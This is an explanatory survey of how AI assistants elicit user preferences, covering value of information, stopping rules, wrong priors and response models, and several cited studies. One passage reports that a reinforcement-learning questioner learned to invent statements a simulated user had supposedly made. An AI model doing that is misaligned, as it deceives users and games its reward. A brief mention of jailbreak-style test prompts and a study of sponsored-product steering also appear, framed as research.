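Two questions can change the booking. If the errors are independent and both answers are "time", the probability of "thrifty" falls to 0.54 and the assistant switches to C. This happens with probability 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.07. C then has an expected utility of 0.7 and A only 0.543, so the pair of questions is worth 0.07 × 0.157, or about 0.011. The assistant needs the second question only if the first answer is "time", so it asks 1.23 questions on average. The plan is worthwhile if each question reduces the user's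 utility by less than about 0.009. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first question, even if that reduction were almost zero.

The stakes are low in this case but can be much higher. Boutilier gives an example with six outcomes, which can be pictured in a ring. The user gives a utility of about 0.95 to two neighbouring outcomes and about 0.05 to the other four, and each neighbouring pair is equally likely to be the favourite. Each pair has a decision that produces one of its two outcomes at random. A seventh decision always produces a safe outcome with a utility of about 0.75.

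Asking whether the user likes one particular outcome leaves at least two possible pairs. Even when only two are left, choosing one of them has an expected utility of (0.95 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.725, which is below the safe decision's 0.75, so every such question has an EVOI of zero. Yet if the answers are free of errors, two or three well-chosen questions identify the favourite pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. A system that asks only when a single question has positive EVOI would make the safe decision without asking anything.

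### Elicitation as a sequence of decisions

Boutilier's POMDP model, which treats the user's utility function as a hidden state, solves this problem by planning the whole interview. At each step, the system either asks a question *q*, which costs *c*(*q*), or makes a decision *d*, which ends the interview and gives the user EU(*d*, *u*). With costs written as positive numbers, the value of having belief *P* is the larger of

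- the highest EU(*d*, *P*) over decisions *d*
- the highest value over questions *q* of −*c*(*q*) + γ × Σ *P*(*r*) × *V*(*P*ᵣ)

where *V* is this same value, calculated for the belief after each answer, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that can make later decisions worth less. Because *V* includes the option of asking again, a question can be valuable for the further questions it makes worthwhile. If the system had to decide after the next answer, *V*(*P*ᵣ) would be the highest EU(*d*, *P*ᵣ), and the comparison would reduce to whether EVOI exceeds the cost, if we leave out the discount.

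The three-flight example can be solved by hand. Suppose the assistant can keep asking questions that users answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Each question reduces utility by 0.05, and there is no discount. Starting from 0.6, the best plan is to ask until either A or B has two more answers in its favour than the other, then book that flight. This takes about 2.9 questions on average and books the user's favourite flight 94 per cent of the time. Expected utility after deducting for the questions is 0.794, compared with 0.75 for asking exactly one question and 0.7 for asking none.

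An assistant that looks only one question ahead does almost as well here, with an expected utility of 0.790 after costs. It stops if the first answer is "price", because another question has an EVOI of only 0.029, but asks again if the answer is "time". The gain from planning further ahead depends on whether answers are useful only in combination, as they are with the ring of outcomes.

Larger problems are much harder, because the system needs a value for every belief it might reach and utilities can vary continuously. Boutilier approximated these values in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, most of the calculation took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time, after which the system could choose each action in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was rough, and the system often got stuck in loops or asked questions that made no sense. Viappiani and Boutilier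 consider the full model impractical for problems of any real size, and Biyik and colleagues also choose one question at a time for this reason. Looking two or three questions ahead is a compromise, and it would be enough in both examples where EVOI is zero.

### When to stop

Any stopping rule that weighs questions against better decisions needs the cost of a question in the same units as utility. On the scale used for the flights, a cost of 0.05 means the user would give up five percentage points of their chance of getting their best flight instead of their worst to avoid a question. For a thrifty traveller who would pay £50 to have A instead of B, that cost is equivalent to £2.50. Boutilier's examples use costs between 0.01 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the same cost for every user. Hurried travellers may dislike questions more, so the cost may depend on the preferences the assistant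 is trying to learn.

The usual rule is to stop asking when no question has an EVOI greater than its cost. Biyik and colleagues also mention stopping when EVOI falls below a chosen tolerance. Both rules can end the questioning far too early, as the ring of outcomes shows.

The expected loss gives a safer test for stopping. No series of questions can be worth more than learning the user's whole utility function, which is worth exactly the current expected loss. If every question would reduce utility by more than that, the system can stop. When the assistant is 95 per cent sure that its user is thrifty, its expected loss is 0.05, so no question that reduces utility by more than 0.05 is worth asking. With this test the system never stops too early, but it can continue the interview when the remaining questions are useless. When the two tests give different results, the system has to look further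 ahead.

Systems that use minimax regret can stop once it falls below a threshold, which guarantees that the user loses no more than that threshold if all their answers were correct. Stopping when the entropy is low gives no such guarantee. The assistant that can't tell a weight of 0.8 from 0.9 still has a full bit of uncertainty, but it can already book the right flight.

A system can also let the user decide when to stop. If it shows the best shortlist each time, the user can book one of the flights or say which they prefer and see another list. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that this removes the need for separate phases of asking and recommending. The user knows better than the system how tiresome the questions have become, but the system has a better idea of how much another answer is likely to improve the list, and it could show the user its estimate.

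## How the loss falls as answers come in

A system can recalculate its expected loss after every answer, but the result is only its own estimate. To check it, researchers need users whose utility functions they already know, so they can calculate each user's actual loss from a recommendation. They have either interviewed people at length beforehand or simulated users.

### The prenatal-testing experiment

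Chajewska and colleagues made this comparison in 2000, for the choice of a prenatal test. Their program finds the best plan under its current belief and estimates the expected loss from recommending it. If the estimate is below a threshold set in advance, the program stops and recommends the plan. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest EVOI, looking only one question ahead, then updates its belief and repeats the process.

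To estimate the expected loss, the program draws many utility functions at random from its belief. For each one, it finds the best plan and calculates how much worse the recommended plan would be for a patient with that utility function. The estimate is the average of these losses.

Each question is one standard gamble with one probability, and the next question is often about a different outcome. The probability could be any value between 0 and 1, but Chajewska and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the program only has to check values at which two plans tie.

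Suppose the user's weight on price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The user chooses between flight A for certain and a gamble between an ideal flight, both cheap and fast, and an awful one that is neither. If the awful flight has utility 0 and the ideal flight has utility 1, A's utility equals the weight on price. Pairs of the three flights tie when that weight is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The user's answer is worth 0.05 to the assistant when the gamble gives a 0.5 probability of the ideal flight, and 0.045 when the probability is 0.3 or 0.7. It is worth only 0.04 at 0.6, where no flights tie.

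The test used the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. Chajewska and colleagues divided the women into five groups and treated each group in turn as new patients, using a prior learned from the other four. They answered the program's questions from the women's recorded utilities instead of asking the women.

The model had 108 outcomes. The ranges in this table cover mothers of different ages:

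| | Looser threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Most questions for one patient | 16 | 16 |
| Average actual loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest actual loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Most of the questions would also have been fairly easy to answer. The probability in the first question was on average 0.41 away from the one at which the patient would have been indifferent, though by the third question this distance had fallen to 0.13.

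The predicted loss started well above the actual loss and gradually approached it as both fell towards zero. The prediction was usually too high, which Chajewska and colleagues regard as safe because the program then doesn't stop asking questions too early.

### Why it is safer to overestimate the loss

If the prior and the response model are right, the expected loss equals the average actual loss among all users who have given the same answers. A consistent difference between the two therefore means that the model, or the program's approximation of it, is wrong.

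Chajewska and colleagues attribute the high initial predictions to a very broad prior. Their sample had too few women to learn how utilities for different outcomes are correlated, so they treated the utilities as independent.

A belief that is too broad can exaggerate the loss. Suppose an assistant thinks its user's weight on price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95, and expects a loss of 0.028 from booking flight A. If its users' weights actually range only from 0.65 to 0.85, their average loss is 0.006. With a threshold of 0.02, the assistant asks another question that it could have skipped.

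In the reverse case, the assistant assumes the narrower range, predicts a loss of 0.006 and books A at once, but its users actually lose 0.028 on average. This mistake is worse than the first, which wastes only a little of the user's time, because it gives users a worse flight than the threshold was meant to allow, and the assistant cannot find out because it has stopped asking questions.

The threshold limits the average loss, so a patient can lose more than the threshold even when the prediction is cautious. With a threshold of 0.02, one patient lost 0.087.

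The "actual" loss is also only as accurate as the utilities recorded in the interviews, and Chajewska and Koller note that eliciting utilities is noisy.

### A conversation about investments

Recent systems can question users in ordinary language and update on their replies. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes one that recommends investment portfolios. A language model words the questions and interprets the free-text replies, but the system stores its belief about the user separately, as 200 guesses at the user's weights on considerations such as risk. After each answer, the guesses that fit it count for more.

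GUIDE first finds out which considerations matter to the user. It then asks the user to compare two portfolios, say which of two considerations matters more, or confirm a rule such as a limit on risk. It chooses questions by expected information gain, which here is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about how the user would rank the portfolios.

The prior comes from a 2024 survey of American investors. A program looks for groups that differ from the average, such as older investors with shorter time horizons. A developer can accept, edit or drop each pattern before GUIDE uses it.

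A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, simulated the users in the test. It played five types of investor, including an aggressive young one and a conservative retiree, each with a hidden weighted-sum utility function. Tiwari and colleagues ran 50 conversations of 15 turns for each type. After every turn, the system recommended one of 75 portfolios, and they calculated the recommendation's regret, which here means the actual loss under the hidden function.

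They compared GUIDE with two earlier systems. OPEN has a language model suggest the features that might matter and then asks the user to compare options. PEBOL also uses a language model to ask questions, but it learns about the options directly instead of learning weights on their features. The table gives the mean regret, including two reduced versions of GUIDE that ask only for comparisons between portfolios:

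| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE, comparisons only, no survey prior or discovery phase | GUIDE, comparisons only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.269 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.233 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

GUIDE's lead over the earlier systems is large, but the comparison wasn't quite even. Tiwari and colleagues ran OPEN and PEBOL with a smaller language model, GPT-5.4-mini, while GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7.

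They credit GUIDE's good start to both the survey prior and the discovery phase, but their results give more support to the discovery phase. Adding only the survey prior to the most reduced version left the regret at turn 1 almost unchanged, at 0.444. Adding the discovery phase as well lowered it to 0.279. The prior may still help when combined with discovery, but they did not test discovery without it.

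The full system's regret more than doubles between turn 5 and turn 15. This should not happen on average if the system's model of the users is right and it updates correctly, because it can always ignore an answer that doesn't help. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late in the interview, questions of a type used less recently can look informative but disturb a belief that already fits well. The version that asks only for comparisons has no such rebound, so it is the better choice for a long interview.

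In normal use, GUIDE would stop before turn 15 if its ranking of the portfolios had settled, which is a test of its uncertainty rather than its expected loss. It also reports a confidence measure based on the gap in expected utility between its best and second-best portfolios, which differs from both. For example, if a travel site listed flight A twice, the gap between the best two options would be zero even for a user known to be thrifty, who would lose nothing by taking either. Tiwari and colleagues report only the actual regret, so their experiment can't show whether GUIDE would stop asking questions at the right time.

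### How much of the work the prior does

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how an assistant should explain something to a person it knows nothing about. One user might want formal definitions, and another might want humour and everyday examples. Each problem has 20 to 30 possible preferences like these, and the belief model uses the 15 most relevant. A typical user cares about only two to four, so a question chosen at random will usually be about something the user doesn't care about.

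Before questioning a user, the system learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. If the user rejects a conversational tone, for example, it infers that they probably like formality and asks about formal definitions next. After five questions, it predicts the rest of the user's profile, and a language model writes an explanation to suit that profile.

Another language model scores the explanations. Bose and colleagues use a scale on which an explanation written with no information about the user scores 0 and one written with the user's full profile scores 100. Their system averaged 80.8 across medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, with the final explanation's score as its reward, averaged 68.5.

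A third method used no questions and assumed that every user had the population's average preferences. It scored 75.5 on average, higher than the trained language model. The five questions therefore reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by only about a fifth, from 24.5 to 19.2.

Choosing questions adaptively made little difference. When the system had learned which preferences go together, five adaptive questions did as well as six random ones. Without those correlations, scores stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions it asked. Most of the system's advantage therefore came from what it had learned about other people.

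Those other people were simulated too. Their profiles came from the same benchmark as the test users, so the learned patterns were likely to fit the test users well, although the test problems were new. A company with records from one group of customers could not assume that patterns learned from them would fit a different group equally well.

### A good decision or the whole utility function

After nine questions, the prenatal-testing program still had little information about many of the 108 utilities, but it had enough for its only task, recommending a test.

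Other methods try to learn the utility function itself. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, track the highest and lowest utility that each sum of money could still have for the user. They find the sum for which these limits are furthest apart and ask a question about it that halves the range.

Suppose the sums run from £0, with utility 0, to £1,000, with utility 1. Because the user dislikes risk, the utility of £250 is at least 0.25, and the assumed limit on how steeply utility can rise allows it to be as high as 1. The method's next question is whether the user would prefer £250 for certain or a 62.5 per cent chance of £1,000. If the user chooses the £250, its utility must be above 0.625; otherwise it is below. The method would select this question even if the user never had to make a decision involving £250.

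Chen and colleagues prove that the range eventually shrinks to the true utility function under certain conditions, one of which is that the user's preferences don't change.

Learning more than the current decision requires is worthwhile if the options will change. Suppose a traveller has said they prefer A to both B and C, so their weight on price is at least 0.7 and booking A carries no risk of loss. The airline then adds flight F, which scores 0.9 for cheapness and 0.5 for speed. F is better than A for anyone whose weight on price is below about 0.83, so booking A could now mean a loss of up to 0.08. If the assistant had learned the weight to within 0.01, it could have estimated the utility of F, or of any other new flight scored on the same two features, to within 0.01.

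*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* needs utilities that can be reused in this way because the set of possible policies for allocating donor hearts changes with the supply of donors, the patients and medical practice. The researchers therefore asked people about the results of whole policies rather than which patient should get a heart. Each option described six results, including the years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups and the distance the hearts travel. The researchers wanted to learn how much weight each person gave to each result.

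### Limiting the number of questions in advance

Most of the methods described so far can measure how much uncertainty remains when they stop, but they can't guarantee beforehand how many questions they will need. The heart-transplant method has such a guarantee, at least on average and for people who never make mistakes.

The program asks up to 30 questions. Each answer rules out the weights that contradict it, and the next question splits the remaining weights near their centre. If the remaining weights still differ too much, the program uses a list of millions of imaginary policy results. It has the user rank a small sample through pairwise comparisons, discards everything that the ranking shows to be worse than the current favourite, and repeats. The list is designed so that a user's favourite item has nearly the same proportions as their weights, so finding it reveals the weights.

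If there are *d* weights and the permitted error is ε, the expected number of questions is at most 30 plus a quantity that grows in proportion to

*d*² × log²(1/ε) × log(*d* log(1/ε))

Doubling the number of weights thus multiplies this second part by a little more than four. The formula gives a rate of growth and leaves out a constant, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many questions to plan for.

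Any method needs some minimum number of questions. Each comparison has three possible answers: the first option, the second, or "too close to call". Twelve questions therefore produce at most 3¹² = 531,441 sets of answers, which isn't enough to tell a million possible users apart, though thirteen might be enough. By this kind of counting, the minimum grows in proportion to *d* × log(1/ε), well below the upper limit.

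Both limits depend on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum. Under only the weaker assumption that people prefer more of each good result, the number of questions needed just to find the best option could grow exponentially with the number of results.

### Real people and simulated ones

In the heart-transplant study, 26 real people from academic communities needed an average of 39.8 questions, with a range from 17 to 74. This was close to what the researchers had found with simulated users.

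Nobody knew the participants' true utility functions, so the researchers could not calculate the loss. Instead, they asked each participant ten more questions and checked whether the learned weights predicted the answers. The predictions were right 75.8 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent excluding the cases that participants found too close to call.

Many of the wrong predictions involved options that the learned weights rated almost equal. Counting predictions that missed by no more than 0.1 in utility as correct raised accuracy to 91.2 per cent. The method's target accuracy would have made this figure 100 per cent if people had answered without error and their preferences had been exact weighted sums. The remaining 8.8 per cent of predictions must have missed because people made mistakes, because their preferences weren't exact weighted sums, or both.

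The weighted sum still did better than the alternatives tested. For thirteen participants who had explained their choices, the learned weights predicted 82.3 per cent of the extra answers, while language models given the explanations predicted at most 79.2 per cent.

The researchers then averaged everyone's weights and designed an allocation policy based on the averages. In a simulation based on past patients, the policy achieved 95 per cent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current American policy. Both percentages measure utility using the learned weights, so they don't show how well those weights reflect the participants' preferences.

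Simulated users allow a more direct test because their utility functions are known, so the loss can be calculated after every answer. Using this method, Tiwari and colleagues found that GUIDE's recommendations get worse in long conversations, which would have been hard to see with real investors. Simulations also make it easy to compare systems on identical users. A system that fails with simulated users who fit its assumptions is unlikely to do better with real people who depart from them.

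Success is weaker evidence. GUIDE assumes that utilities are weighted sums, and its investors' utilities were, so the test couldn't show what happens when that assumption is false. Simulated answers also contain only the errors that the designer puts in. When the heart-transplant researchers added errors of up to 0.1 in utility to their simulated answers, the error in the learned weights grew to as much as about 0.35, against a target of 0.05. Only answers from real people can show how large their errors are.

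Bose and colleagues used a language model to simulate users. When they let these users elaborate on their answers, their reinforcement-learning system learned to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with them, though a real person might have objected. The researchers then switched to simulated users that answer briefly and volunteer nothing. They followed a benchmark whose simulations had been checked against human judgements, but they acknowledge that real users can be inconsistent or change their minds, which their experiment doesn't test.

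Some real users also quit before answering all the questions. Those who abandoned the heart-transplant questions did so after 8.3 on average, and the researchers excluded them from the results. For such users, the quality of a method's recommendation after about eight questions matters, not the accuracy it would reach after 40.

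## Why the loss can persist after many questions

If a user is willing to answer enough questions, an assistant should eventually learn what they want and stop costing them any utility. For a finite list of candidate utility functions, this is sure to happen if the user's preferences stay the same and four other conditions hold:

1. The true utility function is on the list, with a prior probability above zero.
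2. The response model gives the right probability for every answer.
3. A mistake in one answer doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely.
4. The assistant keeps asking questions that separate the true utility function from every other candidate, because the two would produce different answers at least some of the time.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference*, prove how fast this happens. Their program coordinates several AI agents and has to work out each one's hidden preferences, or "persona", from its behaviour. By their argument, the average probability that a system still gives to a wrong candidate after *n* answers is at most

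√(prior odds of the wrong candidate against the true one) × (1 − ρ)ⁿ

where ρ measures how differently the two candidates answer. It is 0 if they answer identically and 1 if they never give the same answer. For a price-or-time question that either kind of user answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, ρ = 1 − 2√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.2. If the user is hurried and the assistant's prior for "thrifty" is 0.6, its average probability for "thrifty" after 20 answers is at most 0.014.

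When one of the conditions fails, the assistant may not be able to detect the failure from its expected loss, because it calculates that loss from the same faulty assumptions. The expected loss can fall to zero while the user's actual loss stays the same or grows.

### A wrong prior

Suppose the assistant believes that 95 per cent of its users are thrifty, when only 60 per cent are. It books A for everyone and predicts an average loss of 0.05. The actual average is 0.4, because the 40 per cent who are hurried each lose 1.

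The user's answers would correct the mistake. Each "time" answer divides the odds of "thrifty" by four, so the assistant switches to B once "time" answers outnumber "price" answers by three. For a hurried user, this takes five questions on average. But with a 95 per cent prior on "thrifty", a single question has an EVOI of zero, so the wrong prior also keeps the assistant from asking the questions that would correct it.

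Asking every user five questions would cut the average loss from 0.4 to about 0.11, but the penalty of 0.05 per question would cancel most of that gain. Asking 100 users one question each requires fewer questions. The assistant predicts that about 77 of them will say "price", but only about 56 will, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

The gap could come from a wrong response model instead of a wrong prior. The same 56 answers would be typical if 95 per cent of users were thrifty but only 57 per cent of users answered correctly. Asking everyone twice would distinguish the two explanations, as it would for the mixed and wavering crowds. With independent errors, 68 per cent of users will repeat their answer if the prior is wrong, and 51 per cent if the response model is wrong.

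A designer who doubts the prior can also keep a list of candidate priors. Hines (2011), in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, calculates a high-end estimate of each option's loss under every candidate and uses the largest. If the list contains the right prior, the wrong ones can make the system too cautious but can't make it underestimate the risk. If the list included both 95 and 60 per cent, and each estimate were a limit that the loss should exceed at most 10 per cent of the time, the assistant would book C, and its users would lose 0.3 on average instead of 0.4.

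As the system serves more users, it rejects priors that the data contradict. Hines tests each prior's predictions about losses rather than about utilities, because two priors that imply the same losses lead to the same decisions.

A prior of exactly zero is a worse mistake, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of each answer and the result is always zero. An assistant that gives hurried users a prior of one in a million would book B for one of them after about 18 questions on average, but with a prior of zero it would never do so. Designers can avoid this by giving every candidate at least a small probability.

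### Priors that help some users and harm others

Shi and colleagues say that prior information can help or hurt. One of their limits on total loss shrinks as the prior becomes more concentrated, but it applies to the average over users whose preferences follow that prior. Their limit for a particular user is larger when the prior gives that user's actual preferences a very low probability.

They also tested this in a simulated taxi service, where each driver had hidden rules about which trips to accept. A dispatcher that gave every combination of rules equal probability scored 11.1 on their measure of utility, and one that learned from the drivers' responses scored 27.6. When they assigned each learned belief to the wrong driver, the score was 6.9. This fits the theory, but the standard errors were about 10, so the difference between 6.9 and 11.1 is weak evidence that confident wrong beliefs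 did worse than equal probabilities.

Language models can supply a prior when there are no records of earlier users. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a language model questions such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. Across seven datasets of real survey answers and trips, before the system had seen any of a person's choices, the resulting priors predicted those choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior.

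Predictions can become more accurate while the probabilities attached to them get worse. For Chinese car buyers, accuracy rose from 36.3 to 43.6 per cent, but the log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, also rose, from 1.100 to 1.150. The ranges the language model gave for its estimates were also far too narrow. In tests on Swiss travellers, Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about 16-fold before the system learned from choices as quickly as it did with a fixed, broad spread. With the original ranges, a system could easily stop asking questions too soon.

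Earlier studies that succeeded with preferences generated by language models assumed that these were reasonably close to real users' preferences, as Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jump Start or False Start?*. A small survey can check this assumption, and may make the language model unnecessary. Measured by log-loss, the priors of Arcanjo and colleagues were as informative as surveying between about 6 and 40 people. With 25 or more people, the survey averages were at least as good on every dataset.

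### A wrong response model

Suppose 20 per cent of users misread the price-or-time question every time they see it. If the assistant asks it five times, each user gives the same answer five times. An assistant that assumes independent errors then calculates an expected loss of about 0.001, but its users still lose 0.2 on average, however often it repeats the question. Rewording the question, or asking for a choice between actual flights, gives users a chance to correct the misunderstanding.

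Bias in users' answers can do even more harm. Suppose hurried users don't like to seem extravagant, so they say "price" 60 per cent of the time. The assistant still expects thrifty users to say it 80 per cent of the time and hurried ones 20 per cent. After 12 "price" answers and 8 "time" answers from a hurried user, the probability it assigns to "thrifty" rises from 0.6 to 0.997. It books A with an expected loss of 0.003, but the user's actual loss is 1.

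In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved a general result about what happens when every candidate is wrong. Under suitable conditions, the posterior settles on the candidates that come closest to predicting the actual frequencies of the answers. If *f* is the actual frequency of an answer and *g* is the frequency that a candidate predicts, the distance is

Σ over answers of *f* × log(*f* / *g*)

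For the embarrassed user, this distance is 0.10 for "thrifty" and 0.38 for "hurried", using natural logarithms. The assistant settles on "thrifty" because 60 per cent is closer to 80 than to 20. The formula does not depend on which flight the user would like, so the candidate that best predicts a user's answers can be the worst one to use for booking their flight.

Shi and colleagues prove that the belief still settles on the truth in the long run if the logarithm of every assumed probability is off by less than ρ. For a question that users really answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, this allows assumed accuracies between about 76 and 83 per cent. The condition is stricter than necessary here, since any assumed accuracy above 50 per cent would eventually lead to the right type. But an assistant that mixed up the two types' answers would become certain of the wrong type just as fast.

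Response models are much harder to build for ordinary conversation. When Shi and colleagues tried their method on role-played conversations, they scored each remark with fixed keyword rules. In one group of scenarios, the probability of the persona they treated as correct rose only from 0.25 to 0.30, and in another it fell to 0.23. The agents' conversations didn't score any better. In earlier runs the belief hadn't changed at all, because the program looked for the other agent's remarks in the wrong place.

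An assistant can allow for biased answers by adding candidates such as "hurried but reluctant to say so". This works slowly from answers alone, because the same 12 "price" and 8 "time" answers would favour that candidate over "thrifty" by only about eight to one. A better remedy is to compare what many users say with what they book when they choose for themselves, and to estimate the response model from the difference.

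### A utility formula that does not fit

More questions can also make a good decision worse. Suppose a user's real weights are 0.6 on price and 0.4 on time, but the assistant considers only the two extreme types. Before asking anything, it books C, which happens to be this user's favourite. The user then answers "price" to about 70 per cent of its questions. After 20 answers, the assistant is almost certain that the user is thrifty and switches to A. Its expected loss has fallen from 0.3 to nearly zero, while the user's actual loss has risen from zero to 0.1.

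*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) describes a method that could have this problem. It uses a language model to predict how each of a set of invented people, or personas, would answer, then estimates which of them a new user resembles. This is reasonable if the set is representative enough. Early on, the method can represent a user who falls between personas by spreading probability over several of them, but with enough answers the probability will usually concentrate on one. Adding personas with intermediate preferences would reduce the loss.

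The formula can also leave out something that matters to the user. Suppose a thrifty parent can't leave before nine because of the school run, and every cheap flight in the assistant's questions leaves at six. The parent picks the faster, more expensive flight each time, and the assistant concludes that they are in a hurry. When a cheap afternoon flight appears, the assistant still books the faster one. Asking about cheap flights at different times of day would reveal the constraint, as would asking whether anything else matters.

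Standard gambles raise a different difficulty, because people may not treat probabilities as expected utility theory assumes. Hines uses prospect theory, a model from psychology in which people give a probability *p* the weight

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

An average value for γ is 0.71, which gives an 82 per cent chance a weight of about 0.70. A person who values flight C at 0.70 would therefore be indifferent between C and an 82 per cent chance of their best flight, and the assistant would record a utility of 0.82. Asking about more gambles would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 0.70.

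This can break minimax regret's guarantee. Hines found that in 44 per cent of 81 pairs of simple gambles, some plausible combination of utilities and probability weights would make the user's loss larger than the supposed maximum. In the remaining pairs, one gamble is at least as good as the other whatever the user's utilities are, so the guarantee could fail in every pair where the choice depended on them. The search shows that such errors are possible but doesn't measure how often they happen.

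Correcting everyone's answers with the same formula is unreliable, because in experiments the formula explained only 39 per cent of the variation in how people depart from neutral weighting. Hines instead developed a new way of asking questions, the Gamble Equivalence Method, which remains compatible with minimax regret when people don't weight probabilities neutrally.

The user may not really have lost anything, because someone who weights probabilities like this might choose the same option as the assistant. Hines assumes that people should maximise expected utility even though they don't. Without that assumption, it is less clear that these users have a true utility function.

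### Pooled answers and hidden context

A system that learns one utility function from many people's comparisons can go wrong even if everyone answers perfectly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as who answered, what mood they were in or what they thought the question meant.

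Suppose a travel site pools comparisons from 60 thrifty and 40 hurried users without recording who is who:

| Flight | Share who prefer it to each of the others | Average share | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 over B, 0.6 over C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 over A, 0.4 over C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 over A, 0.6 over B | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard way of fitting a utility function to such data, with the logistic response model, ranks options by the average share in the third column, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The site would rank A first, although C has the highest average utility. Collecting more comparisons between the same flights wouldn't change this.

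The ranking also depends on which other flights are in the data. If the site adds another in-between flight that everyone likes slightly less than C, C wins all its comparisons with the new flight and its average share rises to 0.67. A stays at 0.6, so C now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility in some cases, for example when people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, subject to a mild technical requirement. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. In the flight example, if the hurried users had ten times as much at stake, B would have the highest average utility, but every comparison would come out the same.

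The paper's example is a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, and the students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

They propose estimating a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something is missing from the data. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, where people had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A standard model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Estimating ranges alone didn't reduce this figure, but choosing responses by the low end of their ranges reduced it to 13.4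 per cent in the better version of the method. The method's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model.

A range can show that users disagree without showing what a particular user wants. The travel site would do better to record the context and ask about it where it can. Even a single traveller could match both rows of the original table, for example by wanting to save money on holiday but time on work trips. The assistant could find out which row applies by asking one question about the purpose of the trip.

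### Different utilities that fit the same answers

Sometimes two utility functions predict the same answer to every question the assistant could ask. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that this is unavoidable if we don't know how people make mistakes. Any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one.

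A user who says "price" 80 per cent of the time might care most about price and usually answer correctly, or care most about speed and usually answer incorrectly. If the assistant considers both possibilities, no number of these answers changes their relative odds. To tell them apart, it has to assume something about people, such as that they answer correctly more often than not.

The assistant doesn't have to be certain of that assumption. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a user of either type gets 80 per cent of answers wrong, and otherwise expects them to get 80 per cent right. As answers accumulate from a user who says "price" 80 per cent of the time, the assistant's probability for "thrifty" approaches 0.993. The expected loss from booking A is then only 0.007, so the ambiguity hardly matters.

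Ambiguity causes no loss if the same option is best under every utility function that fits the answers, as with the weights of 0.8 and 0.9. Skalse and colleagues (2023) worked out which differences between utility functions various kinds of data can't reveal, and compared them with the differences that don't affect the outcome of a given task.

An ambiguity that is harmless for one decision can matter for another. The assistant can't tell from choices between journeys of fixed length whether eight hours has a utility of 0.4 or 0.6, but those choices don't depend on the difference. The earlier choice between a direct flight and a risky connection did depend on it, so the assistant would need to ask a standard gamble question in that case.

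An assistant can also fail to learn which type a user is because it keeps choosing options that both types rate the same. Suppose it asks no questions and learns only from how users rate their flights. Both types rate C at 0.7, so its belief never changes as long as it books C. Shi and colleagues address this by adding a bonus for actions whose results would differ between the candidates. In a simulated game with three agents, the bonus reduced their program's total loss over 20 rounds with all four language models they tried, in one case from 0.985 to 0.360.

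A similar bonus, with the same weight of 0.25, would raise A's score from 0.6 to 0.72 and leave C's at 0.7. The assistant would then book A and learn from the rating. That could be worthwhile for a regular customer, though it would be kinder to ask which option they prefer than to experiment with their journey.

### Questions that favour one product

Whoever writes the questions can also influence the decision. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. Each case had two products scored on three features. A simulated user honestly answered one question about which of two features mattered more, and a separate program then recommended a product without knowing which one was sponsored.

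In one case, headphones A and B had the same battery life, but B was more comfortable and A was better on the remaining feature. The assistant asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more. Two users with very different tastes both said comfort, and the program recommended B to both. B had a higher utility than A for one user (0.801 vs. 0.530) but a lower utility for the other (0.525 vs. 0.760).

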